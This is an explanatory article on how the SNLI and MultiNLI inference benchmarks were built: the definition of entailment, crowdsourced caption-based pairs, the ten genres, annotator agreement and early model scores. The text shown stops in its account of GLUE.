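# How the SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI benchmarks were built and what they measure

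## What natural language inference asks, and the datasets before 2015

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, have used it since the 1990s to test how much of a text's meaning a program can recover. Many call it recognizing textual entailment (RTE). The best-known English datasets for it are SNLI (2015), MultiNLI (2017) and Adversarial NLI (2019). The question, the labels and some of the problems in all three come from earlier work.

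Each example pairs two texts, a premise that is taken as given and a hypothesis that the system has to judge. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, prints the SNLI premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog" with one hypothesis for each label.

- "A woman is on the phone" is definitely true if the premise is, so the label is entailment.
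- "A woman is walking her dog" is possibly true. There is a dog beside her, but it may not be hers and she may be standing still. The label is neutral.
- "A woman is sleeping" is definitely false of a woman who is talking on the phone, so the label is contradiction.

Entailment can hold in only one direction. The premise entails "A woman is on the phone", but that sentence doesn't entail the premise, because it doesn't mention the dog.

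### What a reader would infer

"Definitely true" resembles the definition of entailment in formal linguistics, where one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible world in which the first is true. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), NLP researchers have rarely if ever scored systems against that definition, because it assumes that the meanings of words and constructions stay the same in all contexts.

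The working definition of entailment comes from the first RTE challenge, a competition that PASCAL, a European research network, ran in 2005. Its organizers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. In their guidelines, they asked annotators to accept inferences that were very probable though not certain. For example, one text reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as true because ordinary readers would make that inference, even though he could logically have survived until 1994.

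So the standard is looser than logic, and *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of how. "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "There are Algerians in France" only for somebody who knows where Paris is, and Paris could in principle have belonged to another country. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" leads readers to conclude that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Later text can also cancel inferences like the second ("in fact, all of them did"), whereas adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid.

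In other cases, the reader's standard is stricter than the logical one. Logically, a self-contradictory text entails every sentence, and a set of axioms entails theorems that no reader could derive. Neither counts as entailment under the reader's standard, because nobody would infer such things from reading the text.

The definition also allows inferences that the challenge organizers plainly did not intend. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could safely infer "I am reading something right now". Korman and colleagues therefore propose that the hypothesis must be something a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring from what the text asserts. This rules out the lion example, but someone must then decide which inferences are justified.

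In *Local Textual Inference: Can it be Defined or Circumscribed?* (2005), Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that the RTE definition needed sharpening. They wanted to limit how much world knowledge annotators could use and to treat three kinds of inference separately: entailment proper, conventional implicature (what a word such as "but" suggests beyond the facts it reports) and conversational implicature (what listeners infer when a speaker says "most" rather than "all"). Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that it was wrong to prescribe which inferences are allowed. He thought annotation should feel natural to people without training, and that NLP should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. In *Robust Textual Inference*, the abstract of a talk he gave that April, he described the aim as drawing conclusions from any text "as a human would",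 with whatever common sense that takes. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) calls his standard probably the loosest definition of the task.

The two sides did agree that "inference" was a better word than "entailment". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find that the main dispute was never formally settled, though the field drifted towards Manning's position. They write that a precise definition risks being impractical and an organic one risks being ill-defined, and that dataset builders have mostly accepted the second risk. There was also a practical reason to accept it, since collecting hundreds of thousands of examples means hiring crowd workers, people paid online who usually have no linguistic training and can't be expected to distinguish conventional from conversational implicature. As a result, when two careful readers give different labels, there is no rule for deciding which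 of them is right.

### Why researchers took it as a test of understanding

To label such pairs reliably, a system needs word meaning to get from "John bought a novel yesterday" to "John bought a book". It needs syntax to recognize that "The senator thanked the judge" does not support "The judge thanked the senator", which uses the same words. It has to handle quantifiers to infer from three dogs on a sidewalk that there is more than one dog. It also needs knowledge of the world, as in an example from the PASCAL proceedings that goes from "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" to "Peugeot manufactures cars". The output is one of three labels, so a short script can score it. A translation or summary has many acceptable versions, and scoring those is a research problem.

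The challenge organizers also argued that most language applications contain the task in some form. A passage answers a question if it entails the answer rephrased as a statement, and a summarizer can drop a sentence that the rest of the summary already entails. Zaenen and her co-authors criticized the definition, but Poliak quotes them as holding that a system cannot be said to understand language if it cannot handle textual inferences.

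People have sometimes drawn more from that argument than it supports. A system that fails at inference does not understand the text, but one that succeeds may have found an easier way to the right labels, and a single accuracy figure is not enough to rule that out. Poliak makes a related complaint about this whole line of work, that a test-set score does not show which kinds of reasoning a system has mastered.

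### The datasets before 2015

The oldest of these resources is FraCaS, which Robin Cooper and colleagues developed between December 1993 and January 1996. Linguists wrote its problems by hand in nine classes, including quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis, comparatives and verbs of attitude such as "believe". Most of the hypotheses are questions answered yes, no or don't know, which correspond closely to the three labels used in later datasets. FraCaS isolates individual phenomena well, but by Poliak's count it has only about 350 examples.

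The RTE challenges instead took their material from applications. For the first one, annotators gathered pairs from seven settings, including web search, question answering and machine translation, mostly from general news. Half the pairs were true and half false, and "false" covered both contradictions and hypotheses that the text neither entailed nor contradicted. A second judge then labelled each pair without seeing where it came from, and the two agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. The organizers discarded the rest, and one of them removed a further 13% or so as controversial. These cuts removed about a third of the original examples and left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing.

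Sixteen groups submitted systems. The two best systems that answered every pair got 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A simple program outside the competition, which used little more than the words shared between text and hypothesis, got 56.8%. Five groups used logical provers and gained no clear advantage from them. The results were hard to interpret because the test set had only 800 pairs, so a system needed more than 53.5% to show, at the usual level of significance, that it was not guessing. In a separate manual analysis, Lucy Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that an ideal system using syntax alone could settle 37% of the test pairs, and 49% with a thesaurus added.

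The challenge's data also contained an early example of a pattern unrelated to inference. The annotators had tried to keep word overlap from revealing the answer, but they overcorrected, and pairs with very high overlap were more often false than true. Several teams noticed this, and it affected the design or scores of some of their systems.

Seven more challenges followed, the last in 2013. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), the fourth and fifth required systems to recognize contradiction as well as entailment. The datasets remained small. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, puts the challenges at fewer than a thousand examples each. That is true of each half of the first challenge, but not of the two combined. Either size is far too small to train a neural network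 that has to learn about words from the examples alone.

*A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) introduced SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), an improvement on earlier datasets. It contained about 10,000 English sentence pairs for testing models that build sentence meanings out of word statistics. The researchers left out named entities and telegraphic language so that the test would depend on how words combine. Crowd workers scored each pair for relatedness and labelled it entailment, contradiction or neutral, the same three labels that SNLI would use a year later. But only 4,500 pairs were for training, and Bowman and colleagues note that SICK's partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns. Far larger collections with millions of entailments already existed, but software had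 labelled them without human checking, so they were noisy. Many pairs in the older datasets also left it unclear whether both sentences described the same event, which can change the label.

### Scores, and the models behind them

Dataset builders usually divide their examples into three parts. A model learns from the training set, its developers use the development set to choose between versions, and they don't use the test set until the end. The test set is kept separate because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorizing them. One classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained on SICK labelled 90.4% of the training pairs correctly but only 77.8% of the test pairs. The test figure measures how well the classifier handles new pairs.

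The usual score is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model's label matches the gold label, which is the label the dataset counts as correct, usually chosen by majority vote of several people. With three equally common labels, guessing scores 33%. When the labels are uneven, always choosing the most common one scores higher. For example, if SICK's neutral and contradiction labels are combined as "no entailment", a program that always gives that answer scores 71%. On that version, Bowman and colleagues tested a system that compared the two sentences by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and it scored only 65.4%.

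Agreement between the annotators needs a similar correction, because people labelling at random also agree now and then. Fleiss's kappa is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all examples, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, found by squaring each label's overall frequency and adding up the squares. If four of five people choose neutral and one chooses entailment, six of the ten possible pairs agree, and that example contributes 0.6 to the average. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of chance. The first RTE challenge shows the arithmetic in its simplest form, with two judges: 80% agreement on two equally common labels gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6, which is the figure the organizers reported. The same 80% on three equally common labels would give 0.7.

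Older models learn the task only from the labelled pairs, sometimes with ready-made word representations. Fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on a large body of ordinary text and trains it further on the labelled pairs. In few-shot prompting, the model isn't trained on the task. The user gives it a handful of solved examples followed by the pair in question, and the model continues the text. Six kinds of model recur in the literature on the three datasets.

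- A word-feature classifier weighs simple clues, such as how many words the sentences share or which words the hypothesis contains.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a running memory forward.
- ESIM, from 2017, adds to the LSTM a step that matches each word of the premise with the most relevant words of the hypothesis, and the reverse.
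- BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns from large amounts of text by filling in missing words, and researchers then fine-tune it.
- RoBERTa, Facebook's version from 2019, keeps BERT's design and trains it for longer on more text.
- A large language model is a much bigger network that learns by predicting the next word, and users mostly give it the task as a prompt.

The three later datasets had different aims. Bowman and colleagues built SNLI for size. Its 570,152 pairs made it about a hundred times larger than any comparable resource, enough for neural networks to learn from. MultiNLI was meant to be more varied and more difficult, and replaced SNLI's photo captions with premises from sources as varied as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. Only Adversarial NLI was designed to defeat a model, by having people write hypotheses until a strong system of the day got one wrong.

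## How SNLI was built from image captions

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, came out of Samuel Bowman's doctoral work in linguistics at Stanford. Bowman wanted to know whether neural networks could learn what sentences mean, but the existing datasets were too small to train them on. His dissertation, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations* (2016), describes training a network on SICK's 4,500 pairs plus 600,000 pairs labelled by software. The network scored 76.9% on SICK's test set, compared with 84.6% for the best system in the 2014 competition. Collecting a much larger set of human labels meant hiring crowd workers, who would need a question with one clear answer, and the usual three labels didn't provide one.

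### One event or two

The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they report the same sinking. If they report two different sinkings, both can be true and the label is neutral. Linguists call the question of whether two expressions refer to the same thing coreference, and these two sentences don't contain enough information to answer it.

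Bowman and colleagues considered fixed rules for whether the two sentences describe the same event, and found that either rule gives odd labels. If annotators always assume a single event, the boat sentences contradict each other, as most readers would expect, but "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" also contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no one event could be both. If annotators never assume a single event, the sandwich pair sensibly becomes neutral, but so do the boat sentences, and almost the only contradictions left are between sweeping universal claims. Entailment has the same problem. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

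Other dataset builders had the same problem. For GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tests, researchers judged coreference by how much corroborating detail the two sentences shared. They also suggested merging neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailment" label, in a passage reproduced in *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025). This resolves the boat example, where the dispute is between those two labels, but not the tourist one, and it loses contradiction as a category.

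SNLI's builders made every sentence a description of a photo. The slides *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, replace the question "One event or two?" with "One photo or two?". A caption about Ginsburg's appointment and the caption "A man eating a sandwich for lunch" can't belong to the same photo, so it no longer sounds strange to say that one rules out the other. This is in effect still the single-event rule, but people can apply it without training.

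Bowman and colleagues describe the coreference issues as "not completely solved, but greatly mitigated". In their example, a worker given the premise "A dog is lying in the grass" could reasonably picture a photo of one dog and write a contradiction about that dog.

### Writing the pairs

The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 images, which crowd workers had written for an earlier project. The workers had not taken the photos, so they mostly described what was visible. A photographer might instead have written "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula". About 4,000 more pairs, all in the training set, came from a pilot study that used a different image collection, VisualGenome.

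Bowman's team posted the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw one caption without its photo and had to write three new captions, using "only the caption and what you know about the world". The instructions gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field".

- The first had to be "definitely" a true description of the photo, for example "There are animals outdoors".
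- The second was one that "might be" true, for example "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".
- The third had to be "definitely" false, for example "The pets are sitting on a couch". A note explained that the dogs cannot be both running and sitting.

For each caption, a worker wrote one entailment, one neutral and one contradiction hypothesis, so the three labels came out almost equally common. The team hid the photo from workers so that a reader could work out the label from the text alone. Workers imitated the wording of the examples they were shown closely enough to leave patterns that help a model guess the label.

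About 2,500 workers took part, without an annotation manual. In *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (2016), a post on the Stanford group's website, Bowman presents this as an advantage, because the labels reflect people's intuitive judgments about what sentences mean. Manning, one of SNLI's four builders, had argued for this approach in 2006. Workers did get a page of frequently asked questions, which allowed noun phrases as well as full sentences, set no minimum length and warned against reusing one sentence under many captions. The team revised the page about ten times to discourage overly regular writing. They also threw out around 100 faulty pairs, some with premises such as "The image didn't load".

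### Checking the labels

For 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the data, four more workers each chose a label. With the writer's label, that made five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label. The premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" got three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. Pairs on which no label got three votes are in the published files, but researchers normally leave them out of training and scoring.

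| Outcome of the five votes | Share of validated pairs |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 58.3% |
| Three or four agree, including the writer | 32.9% |
| Three or four agree, against the writer | 6.8% |
| No label gets three votes | 2.0% |

Fleiss's kappa was 0.70 overall, or about 80% agreement between any two annotators. It was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Bowman and colleagues thought the disagreement reflected both the limits of crowd work and real uncertainty about what follows from everyday sentences. They also thought kappa probably understated agreement because the pool of annotators was large and uneven.

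The team first admitted checkers based on their past approval ratings, but found that some were guessing at random and eventually restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. A broader group might well have agreed less.

Every pair in the development and test sets went through this check, but most training pairs carry only the writer's label. If those pairs resemble the validated ones, a vote would have overturned or failed to confirm the label on nearly 9% of them, or about 45,000 pairs. A model can learn from data with that many doubtful labels, but the training labels are noisier than the test labels.

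### The finished dataset and the first scores

The training set has 550,152 pairs, and the development and test sets have 10,000 each. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one set. Premises average 14.1 words and hypotheses 8.3. Workers tended to write hypotheses of about seven words, just enough to make the label clear.

Bowman tagged 100 test pairs by hand for his 2016 post and found that 47 needed common sense beyond the meanings of the words. For instance, inferring "A girl is playing in snow" from "A girl makes a snow angel" requires knowing how people make snow angels. In 28 pairs, a word in one sentence entailed or contradicted a word in the other, as "duck" entails "bird". Only one pair formed a contradiction by inserting a negation, which had been fairly common in SICK.

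The first models trained on SNLI performed about equally well. One of them, a classifier based on word features, got 78.2% of the test set right. Its features included the number of words the two sentences shared, the difference in their lengths, every word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis, and pairings of premise words with hypothesis words of the same part of speech. Its accuracy fell to 71.6% without the pairings of two-word sequences, and to 50.4% when Bowman and colleagues removed every feature that identified a particular word, leaving only overlap and length.

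The other was an LSTM, which turned each sentence into a list of 100 numbers without seeing the other sentence. A small network then compared the two lists and chose a label. The LSTM model scored 77.6%. A version that simply added up the word representations, ignoring word order, got 75.3%, so reading the words in order added only about two points. Still, no neural network had been competitive on the task before. The classifier and the LSTM were both still improving when the training data ran out, the LSTM slightly faster. By January 2016, other groups had raised the best published accuracy to 86.1%. The highest score in the results table on Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* page is 93.1%, from a 2021 RoBERTa model.

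Some of the models' errors come from the use of photo captions as premises. Workers usually kept the caption's main subject as the subject of their own sentence, which made the pairs coherent but also gave models a pattern to rely on. One premise describes a German shepherd biting a man in padded arm protection, and every model Bowman and colleagues tested predicted that it entailed "A man bit a dog".

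They also tested whether training on SNLI helps with another dataset, SICK. The LSTM's accuracy on SICK's test set depended heavily on its training data.

| Training data for the LSTM | Accuracy on SICK |
|---|---|
| SNLI only | 46.7% |
| SICK only | 71.3% |
| SNLI, then SICK | 80.8% |

The first figure is lower than the 56.7% a program would get by always answering neutral. The LSTM labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suggest that small differences in how the two tasks were presented to annotators may be the cause. The photo rule would produce this kind of error, because it teaches a model that descriptions of two different scenes contradict each other.

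The last figure shows that the LSTM had still learned something reusable from SNLI. After further training on a few thousand SICK pairs, it beat the word-feature classifier's 77.8% on SICK, although it stayed below the competition's best. The team also tried the method on the third RTE challenge, which had only 800 training pairs and an unfamiliar kind of text, but no version gave competitive results.

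### What the labels mean outside the photo

The confusion between neutral and contradiction also matters when people use these models for other work. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, studied the assumption that premise and hypothesis refer to the same context. In SNLI, all five annotators agreed that "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road". That label is right if both sentences describe the same photo, but Chen and colleagues point out that otherwise the pair is most naturally neutral.

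To see the practical effect, Chen and colleagues collected 1,143 pairs of a factual claim and a Wikipedia sentence that might be about something else, and labelled them by hand. A language model trained only on SNLI found 94% of the real contradictions, but only about 8% of the pairs it called contradictions were real ones. That share was 11% when the model was trained only on MultiNLI, and 19% when it was trained on Adversarial NLI. The sample was hard because they had picked pairs that another inference model had already labelled entailment or contradiction.

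So the labels depend on an unstated assumption about the scene. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ask which logical relation the labels encode once that assumption is in place. The simplest candidate for entailment between a premise *a* and a hypothesis *b* is the "if *a* then *b*" of propositional logic, which is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false. Contradiction would then be "if *a* then not *b*", which is false only when both are true. At least one of the two always holds, so no pair could be neutral, which rules this candidate out.

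The other two readings consider every possible situation, not just the actual one. In the table, □ means "in every possible situation", ◇ "in at least one", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not".

| Label | Strict conditional | Strict conditional, premise possible |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | □(*a* → *b*) | ◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → *b*) |
| Contradiction | □(*a* → ¬*b*) | ◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → ¬*b*) |
| Neutral | ◇(*a* ∧ *b*) ∧ ◇(*a* ∧ ¬*b*) | neither of the above |

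The strict conditional allows neutral pairs, but it fails when the premise *a* is impossible. An impossible premise is true in no situation, so it both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. Requiring *a* to be possible gives each pair exactly one label. SNLI's design meets this requirement almost automatically because its premises describe real photos.

Blanck and colleagues tested the two readings on a RoBERTa-based model trained on SNLI and some machine-written pairs. They rearranged sentences from pairs the model had labelled correctly and compared its new labels with what each reading predicts. In one test they reversed the contradictions. Under the strict conditional, if *a* contradicts *b* then *b* must contradict *a*. If the premise has to be possible, it follows only that *b* does not entail *a*, since *b* might itself be impossible. The model labelled 79.5% of the 3,023 reversed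 pairs contradiction, 20.1% neutral and 0.4% entailment, so the first reading's prediction was right for 79.5% of pairs and the second's for 99.6%. From this and similar tests, Blanck and colleagues conclude that the second reading fits better, but they say they cannot fully separate the two.

The evidence for the second reading is weaker than those percentages suggest. Its prediction allows two of the three labels, so it is easier to satisfy. It also makes a reversed contradiction neutral only when the hypothesis describes something impossible, which few invented photo captions do. Blanck and colleagues looked at 50 of the reversed pairs that the model had labeled neutral, and in half of them the new premise began with something like "The man" and the new hypothesis with "A man". The model may have stopped treating the two as the same man. If so, many of the 20% are another case of the coreference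 problem and have no bearing on which conditional is right. The test also measures what a model learned from the labels, which is only indirect evidence about the people who chose them.

Whichever reading is right, "every possible situation" has to mean every reasonably ordinary one. In *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools*, Marji, Nighojkar and Licato (2020) ran a theorem prover on SNLI and found the premise "Two young girls hug" paired with the hypothesis "The girls are happy" and labelled entailment. They counted the label as a mistake, because people can hug when they are sad. But workers were allowed to use what they knew about the world, and someone picturing the photo could reasonably defend the label. Bowman says in his slides that SNLI's entailments aren't logically strict.

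The neutral label also depends on workers seeing only the caption, because a photo usually shows more than its caption mentions. Researchers later built a version of SNLI that uses the photo as the premise instead of the caption. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) checked a random sample of 150 neutral pairs against the photos and found that about 31% of the labels were wrong. A larger correction in *e-ViL* (2021) changed 39% of the neutral labels to entailment or contradiction. The original labels were correct for SNLI, where neutral meant that the caption did not settle whether the hypothesis was true.

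In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same five people label 225 originally neutral SNLI pairs, first with the caption and later with the photo. The majority label changed for 51.1% of the pairs. That isn't an estimate for SNLI as a whole, because the researchers had chosen pairs so that two-thirds already had a different label in the photo version. With the photo, disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85, with no clear change on average, so missing visual detail cannot be the main reason people disagree about these pairs.

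### What captions leave out

A caption describes one visible moment, which limits what SNLI can test. Bowman's 2016 post lists tense, timelines, opinions and beliefs among the things that don't show up in SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), who introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, add modality, as in "should", and say that time, belief and modality are too rare in SNLI to affect a model's score. Abstract subjects such as a law, an argument or a company's finances are also missing, because they can't be photographed. Captions also seldom say what is *not* the case. When Marji and colleagues first ran their prover on SNLI, without any added word knowledge, it predicted no contradictions because the sentences almost never contained a negation.

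These gaps can hide a system's weaknesses. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a system that converts sentences into graphs using a fixed list of 28 relations. The list can't distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953", has no relation for "taller than" or "at least three", and loses the nested structure of "X believes that Y". These limitations barely affect the system's results on SNLI. On Adversarial NLI, where dates and comparisons are frequent, the same limitations, coreference errors and the truncation of long premises together account for most of its remaining shortfall.

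## How MultiNLI extended the method to ten genres

Williams and colleagues released a draft of MultiNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, in the first half of 2017. They criticized SNLI for taking all its premises from a single genre, photo captions, and for no longer separating strong models, because the best were within a few points of human accuracy. ESIM, roughly level with the best systems of the time, got 86.7% of SNLI's test set right, while a single annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. The 89.0% is slightly inflated because the annotators' own votes helped decide the gold label.

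The team kept SNLI's method and changed where the premises came from.

### Ten sources and five prompts

Nine of the ten sources are parts of the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of American texts and transcripts. The team compiled the tenth, fiction, from freely available works by writers including Isaac Asimov and Agatha Christie. The last column of the table shows ESIM's accuracy after training on MultiNLI.

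| Genre | Source of the premises | Training pairs | Average premise (words) | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Novels and stories, 1912–2010 | 77,348 | 14.4 | 73.0% |
| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases from public websites | 77,350 | 24.4 | 74.8% |
| Slate | Popular-culture articles from the magazine, 1996–2000 | 77,306 | 21.4 | 67.9% |
| Telephone | Transcripts of calls, 1990–91 | 83,348 | 25.9 | 72.2% |
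| Travel | Berlitz guidebooks, early 2000s | 77,350 | 24.9 | 73.7% |
| 9/11 | Report of the US commission on the 2001 attacks | 0 | 20.6 | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face | Transcripts of conversations, early 2000s | 0 | 18.1 | 71.2% |
| Letters | Fundraising letters, late 1990s and early 2000s | 0 | 20.0 | 74.7% |
| OUP | Five Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | 0 | 25.7 | 71.7% |
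| Verbatim | Short pieces on language for general readers, 1990–96 | 0 | 28.3 | 71.9% |

The team removed duplicates, very short sentences, formulae, references and lists, and otherwise left the text almost unchanged. One telephone premise begins "someone else noticed it and i said well i guess that's true". The contradiction written for it is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all."

A prompt about photos would make no sense for a government report, so the new prompts asked about "the situation or event in the line". Workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The prompt had five versions, each with its own examples and page of frequently asked questions. One version covered the five written non-fiction genres (Slate, OUP, government, Verbatim and travel), and another covered the two spoken genres.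 Fiction and letters each had their own version, as did the 9/11 report, because its content could be upsetting. The sentences were written by an organized group of 387 people on Hybrid, a crowdsourcing platform similar to Mechanical Turk, compared with about 2,500 workers for SNLI.

Four more workers then labelled each development and test pair, as in SNLI. To encourage care, the researchers labelled 1% of these pairs themselves and paid a dollar each time a worker's answer matched theirs.

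| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| An individual label matches the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| The writer's label matches the gold label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| No label gets three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Williams and colleagues had expected lower agreement, since they saw no reason to assume that a device like SNLI's photo rule would work on abstract prose. After some trial and error with the prompts, and discussion with the workers, agreement was almost the same as SNLI's. They took this as a sign that the workers shared a single definition of the task. That definition was probably close to SNLI's. Chen and colleagues' earlier finding, that only 11% of the contradictions a MultiNLI-trained model predicted were real, is what one would expect if the workers had assumed that both sentences were about the same situation.

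Some premises are hard to interpret out of context. In "Met my first girlfriend that way," it is unclear what "that way" refers to. A worker paired this premise with "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later," which three of the four checkers called a contradiction and one called neutral. It is hard to say who was right without the rest of the conversation.

### What the wider range added

To measure how much MultiNLI widened the range of language, Williams and colleagues searched its development set and SNLI's for 13 linguistic features, using a parser for some and word lists for others. These are some of the largest differences.

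| Share of pairs containing | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers ("many", "all", "few") | 33% | 63% |
| Modals ("can", "should") | under 1% | 28% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% |
| Belief verbs ("know", "think") | under 1% | 19% |
| Time terms ("today", "then") | 19% | 36% |
| Discourse markers ("however", "despite") | under 1% | 14% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% |
| Conditionals ("if") | 4% | 15% |

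MultiNLI's premises were also longer than SNLI's, averaging 22.3 words versus 14.1, and workers copied less from them. In SNLI, 2.5% of hypotheses are the premise with words deleted, compared with 0.9% in MultiNLI.

These are counts of words, so a pair can be counted for containing "believe" even if its label doesn't depend on what anyone believes. ESIM's accuracy was 71% on pairs with belief verbs and 72% on pairs with modals, against 72% overall. Either ESIM handled belief and modality as well as everything else, or many of those words made no difference to the answer. It scored about three points lower on pairs with comparatives and about three points higher on pairs with negation. The gain on negation is probably because 48% of the pairs containing a negation are contradictions, so a model can use the word as a clue to the label without understanding it.

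Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) tagged 1,000 development pairs, mostly by hand, for *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, a competition built on MultiNLI. The weakest area was reasoning about quantities and times, where the baseline and the three systems with detailed results scored between 33% and 54%, which is poor for a three-way choice. In one such pair, the vice chairman joins a conference shortly before 10:00 and the secretary shortly before 10:30 in the premise, but the secretary joins first in the hypothesis. These pairs made up only 3% of the matched sample and 8% of the mismatched one.

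### Matched and mismatched genres

MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, all from the first five genres in the table of sources. The development and test sets have 20,000 pairs each, 2,000 from every genre. Half of each set is *matched*, from genres in the training data, and half is *mismatched*, from genres that aren't. Most successful language systems of the time had trained on text that closely resembled their test data, and Williams and colleagues wanted to measure how much accuracy a model lost on unfamiliar kinds of text.

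The MultiNLI paper tests three neural models. The simplest adds up the representations of a sentence's words. The second is a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions, and the third is ESIM.

| Training data | Model | SNLI test | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Word sum | 80.6% | – | – |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 81.5% | – | – |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.7% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | Word sum | 51.5% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
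| MultiNLI | BiLSTM | 50.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| MultiNLI | ESIM | 60.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Both | ESIM | 79.7% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

Each model scored about 15 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, which answered the complaint that SNLI was too easy. Adding SNLI to the training data didn't improve scores on MultiNLI. ESIM scored only 0.2 points lower on genres missing from its training data than on familiar ones, and the BiLSTM scored no lower.

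The same thing happened in the RepEval competition, which was open only to systems that turned each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers without looking at the other sentence. The best single model scored 74.5% on matched pairs and 73.5% on mismatched ones. The best system overall, an ensemble of several models voting together, scored 74.9% on both. Nangia and colleagues were surprised and concluded that the systems had probably learned fairly general ways of representing meaning.

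The other explanation is that the five unseen genres weren't very different from the training genres. Williams and colleagues had also trained the word-sum model on one genre at a time. The version trained on telephone calls scored 63% on face-to-face conversation, nearly a point better than on telephone calls. The version trained on Slate did best of all on the 9/11 report and on Verbatim. So several of the mismatched genres closely resembled a genre in the training data. Also, only the premises changed genre, because the same group of workers wrote all the hypotheses from similar prompts.

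Differences in difficulty between genres also hide some of the accuracy lost on unseen genres. ESIM scored lowest on Slate, a training genre, by more than three points. Its average on the other four training genres is 73.4%, about a point above its average on the five unseen ones.

ESIM scored only 60.7% on SNLI after training on MultiNLI, 26 points below the version trained on SNLI. Some of that gap may come from the change of prompt rather than the change of language. The mismatched set differs much less from MultiNLI's training data than SNLI does, so a good mismatched score is weak evidence that a model will transfer to data that other people collected in another way.

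### GLUE and the race to human scores

MultiNLI became a standard test through *GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combined nine English tasks into one score with a public leaderboard. Four of the nine were inference tasks: MultiNLI, data from the old RTE challenges, a set converted from question answering, and a set converted from a test of pronouns. MultiNLI had 393,000 training pairs and the RTE data only 2,500. The MultiNLI team had kept the test labels private, and GLUE's website used them to score submissions. Wang and colleagues did not include SNLI as a task but recommended it as extra training data.

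They also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, each tagged with the phenomenon it tests. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" doesn't entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", but the second sentence entails the first. On a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best of their models trained on MultiNLI scored 28, while human annotators averaged 80.

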